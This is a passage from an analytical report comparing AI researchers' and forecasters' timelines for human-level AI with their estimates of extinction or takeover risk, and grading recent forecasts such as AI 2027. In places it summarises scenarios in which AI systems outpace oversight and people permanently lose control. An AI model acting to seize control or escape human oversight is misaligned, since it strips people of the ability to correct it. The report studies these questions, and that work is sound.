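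Kruel's 2011 and 2012 interviews seem to be better evidence, because each person answered under their own name. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts, 20 of whom gave a full set of dates. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035, earlier than in the Washington or Oxford polls. Yet most of the interviewees seem to have found extinction through AI implausible. The computer scientist Pat Hayes put the probability at zero and called the idea "ludicrous", while Brandon Rohrer gave less than 1%.

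Kruel asked about extinction, so his question missed some people who expected a takeover. Michael Dyer, an AI researcher, was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought we would survive only if our "robot masters" decided to keep some of us. The wording also changed between interviews. At first Kruel asked for the probability of extinction given "badly done AI", which he defined as AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the latest version, in which he asked about extinction within 100 years. The risk was still conditional on such AI being created, but someone who expected that to take 90 years could have given a lower answer simply because little time would be left.

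AI Impacts lists a selection of the answers about extinction without the matching dates, so they can't go into a table. Two of the interviewees, Legg and Abram Demski, can still be compared. Demski, then a doctoral student, gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2027, a year before Legg's mean date. Legg considered AI the greatest risk of the century, but Demski put the chance of extinction at roughly 0.1% and ranked AI below global warming.

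Demski reached this figure by multiplying the probabilities of five conditions. The AI would need to have long-term goals, be unsocialised, find spare computing power on the internet, want something very bad for humans and have no equally capable rivals. None of these depends directly on when human-level AI arrives. Demski also admitted to having given considerably higher estimates before, so the answer was not very stable. The two interviewees' dates for human-level AI were within a year of each other, but their levels of worry were very different, though two people can't show what was typical.

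### Four groups of experts

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people in four groups much the same questions, and 170 replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They then asked respondents to assume that it would exist at some point and to give probabilities for its long-run effect on humanity, so the risk estimates are conditional on its existence.

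The groups were attendees of AGI conferences in Oxford, attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living AI researchers. In the table, the dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the three outcome columns are averages. The chance of superintelligence is the chance that AI will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of the first high-level machine.

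| Group | Replies | 50% date | Extremely good | Neutral | Extremely bad | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 | 28% | 12% | 24% | 90% |
| Philosophy and theory | 43 | 2048 | 17% | 23% | 18% | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 31% | 20% | 6% | 55% |
| Most-cited researchers | 29 | 2050 | 20% | 19% | 8% | 50% |

At first sight, earlier dates went with greater danger in this survey. The AGI group gave the earliest date and the highest probability of catastrophe, and the two groups with the latest dates gave the lowest. The AGI group also gave the least probability to a neutral outcome and the most to the two extremes combined (52%). The Oxford poll of 2011 showed the same pattern, but the two samples came from overlapping circles, so they are not independent.

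But the ordering depends on which date we choose. The Greek researchers had the earliest median date for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, 2020, and they were the least worried. The philosophy group thought catastrophe more than twice as likely as the most-cited researchers did, which is hard to explain by timing because the two groups' 50% dates were only two years apart.

Müller and Bostrom noticed instead that the two groups they called theoretical, from the AGI and philosophy conferences, were much more worried than the two technical ones. The theoretical groups also thought superintelligence was more likely to follow within 30 years of the first high-level machine, by a wide margin in the AGI group. Someone who expects machines to far exceed human ability has more reason to fear them, whenever that first machine arrives.

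These results may partly reflect who chose to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". Response rates ranged from 10% among the Greek researchers to 65% in the AGI group. Some sceptics who did answer disliked the question about danger. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, Tom Ziemke objected that it forced "non-believers" to assume that such machines would exist, which made their answers hard to interpret.

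People who think human-level AI is impossible have no date to compare with their views on danger. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, seven respondents ticked "never" for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the averages exclude those answers. If those seven also thought AI harmless, leaving them out would make the link between earlier dates and greater danger look weaker than it was.

Some comments suggest combinations of views that the averages don't show. Eray Özkural thought programs with human-like abilities were near, and expected people soon to forget "the imaginary threats posed by evil military robots". C. D. Spyropoulos doubted that digital computers could ever combine enough human abilities, but thought biological computers might one day do so, and found that prospect frightening.

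### When the dates moved but the risk did not

AI Impacts ran much larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on surveys from 2022, with 738 participants, and 2023, with 2,778, and compares them with a similar one from 2016. The surveys asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher standard than doing nearly all intellectual work, because it includes physical tasks. The surveys then asked participants to assume that such machines would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

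ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date for a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. If expecting an earlier date makes AI researchers think AI is more dangerous, their estimates of the conditional risk should have risen too.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date for a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
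| Wanted more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the average fell from 14% to 9%, and the proportion of people who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median is less sensitive than these measures because many people probably answer in round numbers, so it can stay at 5% even when many individual answers change.

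Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of human-level AI hardly changed, but the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved, and many more respondents wanted society to prioritize safety research. Researchers seem to have become less hopeful over this period. Afterwards, they seem to have come to expect human-level AI much sooner without becoming more afraid.

The surveys did not follow the same people from year to year, so a change in who replied could have hidden a rise in concern. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that people from the new venues had similar opinions to the others. Response rates were low but similar, at 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, according to AI Impacts. The sample would have had to shift considerably toward less concerned people to hide a strong effect of predicted dates on concern.

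A 2019 survey also counts against a close link. It covered authors from the same two conferences as the 2022 survey. AI Impacts gives its median date as 2059, almost the same as in 2016 and 2022, but its median probability of an extremely bad outcome was only 2%.

Estimates of the risk may have stayed flat partly because researchers hadn't changed their minds about what would happen after human-level AI arrived. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years. If people fear AI mainly because they expect it to quickly become far more capable than humans, expecting human-level AI sooner wouldn't necessarily make them think it more dangerous.

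The risk by a given date did rise, because the machines were expected sooner. Suppose someone held the median view in each survey and assumed that any catastrophe would come as soon as the machines did. In 2022, this person would have given a 50% chance of such machines by 2060 and a 5% chance of disaster if they came, making the risk 2.5% by 2060. In 2023, the same person would have put the risk at 2.5% by 2047. It would be true to report that the danger had moved 13 years closer, even though the person still gave a 5% chance of disaster if the machines came.

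These comparisons between whole groups can't show whether the most worried researchers in 2023 gave the earliest dates, but the individual answers could. Every participant in 2023 received the outcome question, and 1,714 of them also estimated when the machines would arrive. With that many people, even a correlation of 0.05 would be distinguishable from chance. But Grace and colleagues concentrate on the answers to each question separately. A published figure for the link would be stronger evidence than most of the smaller surveys combined.

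Even that figure would probably understate the link, because people's dates depended heavily on the wording. Some participants gave the year by which the machines would have a 50% chance of existing, which implied a wait of 17 years. Others gave the probability for particular years, which implied a wait of 34 years. Another group was asked when machines could do every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same question, and their answers gave a date of 2116. Computing the correlation among people who answered the same version of the question would avoid this problem.

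### Researchers who thought AGI too far away to worry about

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and published correlations between individual answers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5. Those who agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". The correlation was 0.33, so either answer accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other.

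This is weaker support than it seems for the suspicion that people fear AI when they expect it soon, because the statement about AGI being too far away combines a date with a judgement about worry. Of two people who expect AGI in 2060, one who thinks people should prepare now would disagree with the statement, while one who thinks the danger is nonsense might agree. Some correlation with the other statement was therefore almost inevitable. Field also asked about "timelines", but that question was about when people thought we *should* build AGI, not when they expected it.

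Another statement in Field's survey, that existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI, is closer to a forecast, since people who agree with it probably expect AGI sooner on average. The few AI safety researchers in the sample agreed much more than the academics did (an average of 3.6 against 2.4) and were much less likely to call the risks overstated (1.6 against 3.3). But engineers and researchers in industry were slightly less inclined than the academics to think AGI was too far away to worry about, yet slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated.

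Familiarity with the arguments may matter about as much as timing. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). They were not significantly less likely to think AGI was too far away. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but worried people also have more reason to read about them. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong views on either side may have been more likely to take part.

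### People who work on AI safety

The people who worry most about AI tend to have short timelines. Conjecture (2023), an AI safety company, surveyed 23 of its employees in April 2023. The median respondent gave a 70% chance that humanity's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and nobody gave less than 10%. Most of those who gave a date expected AGI in 2030 or 2035. The question about danger had no deadline, so expecting AGI sooner didn't automatically raise the probability.

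These answers differ sharply from those of AI researchers in general, whose median date that autumn was 2047 and whose median risk was 5%. But people choose to work at such a company partly because they are already worried, and once there they hear each other's arguments every day. Conjecture acknowledged that the respondents had probably also anchored on the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users then expected AGI in 2031. Their similar dates therefore may not be 18 independent judgements.

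The February 2026 survey allows a better comparison because it includes an individual-level correlation. The respondents were 59 people who attended a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields and agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

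The correlation between dates and risk estimates was −0.25, so people who gave later dates tended to give lower risks. Dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.48 and zero, so the survey is consistent with a moderate link or none.

The question was about risk by 2100, so people who expected AGI sooner could have given higher answers without thinking it more dangerous. That can't explain much of the link, because everyone's 50% date fell between 2027 and 2045, long before 2100. For example, if two people both think AGI would carry a 30% risk, but one is 99% sure it will arrive in time to matter before 2100 and the other, who has a later date, is 85% sure, their risks by 2100 are about 30% and 26%. That difference is tiny compared with the range of answers, which ran from 5% to 95%. A better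 explanation may be that people with early dates think there is too little time left to make AI safe.

The question also covered disasters that have nothing to do with AI, and people disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One respondent did not count a future in which humans had deliberately handed control to a successor species that kept many human values. This report defines takeover only by who holds decisive control, so that future would count as takeover if the successors were AI systems.

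The way attendees were selected may have hidden part of the link. Someone who thinks AGI is far away will probably make a career in AI safety only if they think AGI would be very dangerous, while someone who expects it in 2029 may join with a much lower estimate of the danger because the problem seems urgent. Attendees with late dates would then be more worried than most people with late dates, which would weaken the correlation at the meeting. The correlation could be stronger in the wider population, though the surveys of AI researchers between 2016 and 2023 show little sign of that.

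Expected dates did seem to affect how people wanted to allocate resources. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more of the field's resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), while those with later dates leaned quite strongly towards putting in less. The question was about how to spend the next dollar or hour of work, so people could disagree about it while giving the same estimate of the risk. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 rather than 2029 has more time to prepare and can reasonably spend some of the money on something else first.

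## Have worried forecasters judged recent AI progress worse than others?

People who worry about AI have judged its recent progress no less accurately than other forecasters. In the largest tournament to ask about both near-term events and long-term risk, people's accuracy over nearly three years was almost unrelated to how much long-term risk they expected. On questions about AI, the more worried groups were usually more accurate, because most forecasters since about 2021 have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Some worried people still expected changes too early, particularly in AI's effects on politics and work.

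Recent forecasts of smaller steps are a fairer way to compare forecasters than forecasts of human-level AI. Human-level AI has not arrived, so the only forecasts of it that have been proven wrong are those that predicted it too early. A forecast of an AI system's test score in a given year can prove too high or too low.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had consistently made accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear war. They forecast first alone and then in teams, and they could win money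 for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others.

The two groups disagreed most about AI, and months of argument changed few minds. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

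The experts were probably more worried than their fields as a whole. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in disasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI's results on difficult tests. Three were about MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the average probability that each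 group assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried, underestimated it more. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, but there it made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect their own field to move quickly, which makes their forecasts more accurate only when progress is fast.

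Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The least accurate participants didn't give the highest risks, which they should have done if worried people were generally credulous about technology. The most accurate participants weren't noticeably more worried either.

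This counts only mildly against the suspicion. The accuracy score covered topics from bioweapons to carbon capture, so someone could judge AI well and still score badly by being too optimistic about hydrogen. The people most and least concerned about AI also agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-range indicators. Two people who make the same short-range forecasts will get the same scores even if only one of them expects extinction by 2100, so the tournament had limited ability to distinguish the two groups.

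The four AI results favour the more worried group, the experts, but how strongly depends on whether they were four separate surprises. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities makes the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, produced all four, the ratio is closer to 2.5. The true ratio is probably nearer the lower figure, because the same models and training methods drove progress on all four tests.

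The AI experts also knew more about AI, which alone could explain their advantage. Comparing worried and unworried experts on the same AI questions would separate the effect of worry from that of expertise. A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, but it did not allow that comparison either. The concerned group, which gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, consisted entirely of domain experts. The sceptics, who gave 0.12%, were mainly superforecasters.

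More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. For one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

### Other contests and surveys

Superforecasters had made the same mistake before. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a forecasting contest in 2021 on how AI models would score on the MATH and MMLU tests. The superforecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, but he made much better forecasts the following year.

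The participants in the 2022 tournament also badly underestimated spending. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million, but companies had already passed $100 million by 2023. Discussion made the experts less accurate, because they had started with much higher figures and then lowered them.

The errors were more mixed in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the forecasts in 2019. Prieto (2023) examined them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, when 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction.

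This might mean that AI's abilities improve faster than people expect while its wider effects lag behind. Prieto doubted that the tournament could show this, because some of the questions had little to do with AI progress. The computing questions, for example, relied on a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The forecasters were also not very accurate, averaging 0.70 compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the site.

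An earlier set of Metaculus questions comes closer to testing worried people. Its forecasters were AI safety experts and some of the site's best predictors. They averaged 1.77 and showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. But that average comes from only 11 questions, which may have been easier, and we can't tell how much the safety experts contributed to it.

AI Impacts asked AI researchers in both 2016 and 2022 when AI would reach 32 milestones, which allows a longer comparison. Alexander checked the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 researchers did far worse. AI reached nine of their milestones sooner than they expected, and they had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, but it had been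 able to do so since 2019.

Alexander's explanation was that people tend to choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. A researcher who says "six years" to show that a problem is hard but not hopeless will predict 2022 if asked in 2016 and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI solves the problem in 2023, the first prediction will be off by one year and the second by five, although both came from the same habit. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later, about half as far as it would have moved if respondents had always given the same number of years.

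The 2016 researchers also look better because Alexander scored them in 2023, before one of their forecasts proved much too late. They had expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in about 2066, but it was doing so by 2026. Greater worry doesn't explain why the 2016 group did better on the other milestones, since the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in both surveys.

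### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI even after these surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel, LEAP, that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of these forecasts with the results. Todd is a member of the panel and co-founded a charity that encourages people to work on the dangers of AI.

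Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

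AI researchers outside the panel did no better at forecasting progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd, though worried, also made a large error, having given such a result only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

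Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now. This ordering fits the results of the 2022 tournament, but differences in knowledge of AI explain it at least as well as differences in worry do.

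Some prominent people who have warned about AI also predicted advances that did not arrive on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 12 predictions. Five had come due by August 2026, and four of those had failed. Geoffrey Hinton expected radiologists to be obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce during 2025.

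These four misses fit the suspicion better than any of the tournament results do. But the site features the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and three of these people run AI companies and have a commercial reason to promise rapid progress. Hinton made the forecast about radiologists in 2016, years before he became known for warning about AI.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

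Daniel Kokotajlo is perhaps the best-known forecaster who expects human-level AI very soon and fears a takeover. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story describing each year up to 2026. He correctly predicted that chatbots would become popular and that AI companies would earn enough by 2023 to recover training costs of over $100 million. He also predicted that models would write notes to themselves before answering and that several AI agents would work together.

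*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) picks out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judges 19 correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Five of the seven wrong predictions were for 2024. The evaluation took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact totals mean little. The result is still impressive for a detailed story, because each added detail is another chance to be wrong.

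Kokotajlo's mistakes went in both directions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than in his story, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. But he expected companies to build new chip factories faster than they did. He also expected AI propaganda to increase enormously and the internet to split into separate ideological camps.

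Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had basically been wrong about propaganda, though he thought its true extent was hard to measure. This error fits the suspicion about worried people quite well, because he feared a particular harm and expected too much of it too soon. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found more broadly that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up but most of his political and cultural ones did not.

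### AI 2027

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was much more alarming. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and quickly becoming superintelligent. In one of its two endings, people permanently lose control.

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a forecast, but its authors' median dates were later. When they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, which is compatible with a later median. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and spread most of the remaining 80% over the decades after it.

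Lifland, posting as elifland, said that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that rewriting a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. Lifland also gave some weight to warning people that things could get crazy very soon. Yudkowsky, though even more worried than they were, thought the title would hurt their credibility when 2027 came.

The authors have since revised their dates several times. The milestones in the table differ. An automated coder is AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that could replace all the company's human researchers.

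| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave earlier dates in April mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than expected. These revisions make the forecasts hard to score as a single prediction, but they show that the forecasters did not just repeat the same date.

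Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, events that take six months in the scenario would take about nine months in reality. By July 2026 they had raised the estimate to about 75%. They graded their own predictions, but they published the individual results, some of which appear here with later checks by Todd and Nardo.

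| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| China brings its AI laboratories together | By mid-2026 | Leading laboratories still competing in December 2026 |

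The scenario therefore had abilities improving somewhat too fast and revenue growing too slowly. Progress at 65% or 75% of the predicted pace counts less against the scenario's authors than it seems to, because they chose a scenario faster than their own median forecasts. The scenario was also more accurate than many cautious forecasts from the same period.

The mathematical model behind the dates had faults. The critic titotal showed that a graph the authors had circulated did not represent the model's typical path. The authors admitted this and paid a $500 reward, but still thought superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. When they later graded their forecast, they found that progress on coding tasks had matched a typical path from the model but reached only 66% of the pace shown on the faulty graph.

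In February 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues judged that AI was speeding up research less than the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. By November, they thought they had been too cautious. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speed-up by then below 4%.

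The November estimate may change again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It is too early to treat the AI 2027 forecasters' new date as confirmed, although the speed of progress did surprise them.

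### Forecasts against METR's measurements

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

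Most of the LEAP panel underestimated this progress. They expected the time horizon at the stricter 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy before joining METR, forecast too low and then too high. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already seemed "much too conservative" because a new model had just reached about 12 hours, and raised the guess to more than 100 hours. The horizon measured in November was 27 hours, much closer to the January forecast than to the March one. However, METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

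Cotra also underestimated AI outside software. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), an August review of ten forecasts for the year, Cotra judged one already wrong because AI had finished two Pokémon games.

The speed of improvement is better established than the exact level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Errors up to that size could put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, so the measurements can't show whether Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was almost perfect or substantially wrong.

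These tests also favour the work AI does best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. METR's November tests included some work that required judgement, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

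Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that these differences make the early forecasts look much too optimistic. Naam compared the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high in both comparisons.

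Naam's comparison seriously challenges the idea that Kokotajlo and his colleagues were roughly right, because their scenario depends on AI doing real research and not just well-defined tasks. But messy work inside a company is hard to compare with a test, and staff may give AI shorter tasks than it could handle. Worried forecasters have predicted AI progress well on tasks with checkable answers, though their record on open-ended work is still unclear.

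Tom Davidson, who researches whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion, treated the date of full automation and the chance of an explosion afterwards as separate questions. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. He moved strongly towards an earlier date for full automation but only moderately towards expecting an explosion, because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress.

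### Were Open Philanthropy's timelines too long?

In 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of being too slow to expect dangerous AI. He said that before ChatGPT it had publicly promoted a median date for human-level AI more than thirty years away and a chance of disaster below 10%. He challenged its defenders to show that people who forecast earlier dates and higher risks had been able to direct substantial funding.

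Yudkowsky's main target was Cotra's 2020 timelines report for Open Philanthropy, which gave a median date of 2050. He had rejected its biology-based method in 2021. In 2025 he said that it would have been better to admit ignorance, and that he had said which way the report was wrong only because people pressed him to.

Open Philanthropy's defenders replied that its reports did not represent the views of all its staff, many of whom had thought the risk was above 10% and expected human-level AI within thirty years. The defenders also said most of its AI safety funding was for scenarios where AI arrived sooner or was more dangerous, because the money seemed more likely to help there.

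Cotra's 2050 date was for software powerful enough to increase the growth of the world economy tenfold, to between 20% and 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Human-level AI might arrive some time before software that powerful, so the date is not quite as late as it looks.

Open Philanthropy was closer to Yudkowsky than to the superforecasters on several questions. In her report, Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, a researcher close to Open Philanthropy, gave 8%, and the superforecasters' average was 2.3%.

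Other participants warned against judging the dispute too soon, because Cotra will deserve credit for resisting AI 2027 and similar forecasts if they prove much too early. They also pointed out that Yudkowsky had given some indication of his own timelines. His bet with Bryan Caplan implied a substantial chance of extinction by 2030, and in December 2022 he suggested that a child conceived then had only a fair chance of living to see kindergarten.

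Yudkowsky seems to have been right that 2050 was too late for human-level AI, though we can't be sure until it arrives. But everyone in that disagreement was worried by ordinary standards, and they still had different timelines. One participant also recalled a private talk in 2018 whose hosts took early dates seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared attracting others to AI without convincing them of the danger. In that case, worried people had a reason to keep short timelines private, which is the opposite of the usual publication bias.

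### Better judgement or a well-timed bias?

More concerned individuals seem to have been about as accurate as less concerned ones. Among groups forecasting AI's abilities, the more concerned ones were usually more accurate, but this doesn't prove they had better judgement. Someone who always expects rapid progress would have done badly in the 1960s and well since 2021, even if their judgement hadn't improved.

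Kokotajlo has not simply said "soon" every time. His 2021 story had AI making no difference to economic growth by 2026, and he moved his dates later before moving them earlier again. But his record also reflects selection. He wrote the story alone as a blog post, and people went back to it because so much of it came true. If a hundred people had written such stories in 2021, we would mostly have heard about the most accurate ones.

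## Did warnings rise in AI booms and fade in AI winters?

Only the current boom fits the pattern of warnings rising in booms and fading in winters well. Takeover warnings have become much more common since about 2009, with peaks in 2014 to 2015 and in 2023, when AI was also attracting more money and attention. But the expert-systems boom of the 1980s seems to have produced few, and people who feared AI founded their first organisations during the long winter that followed. In autumn 2026, AI shares fell sharply while warnings from inside the leading companies grew. People who warned of takeover seem to have responded more to what AI could do than to how investors felt about it, though the two have often moved together.

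### Counting hype and counting warnings

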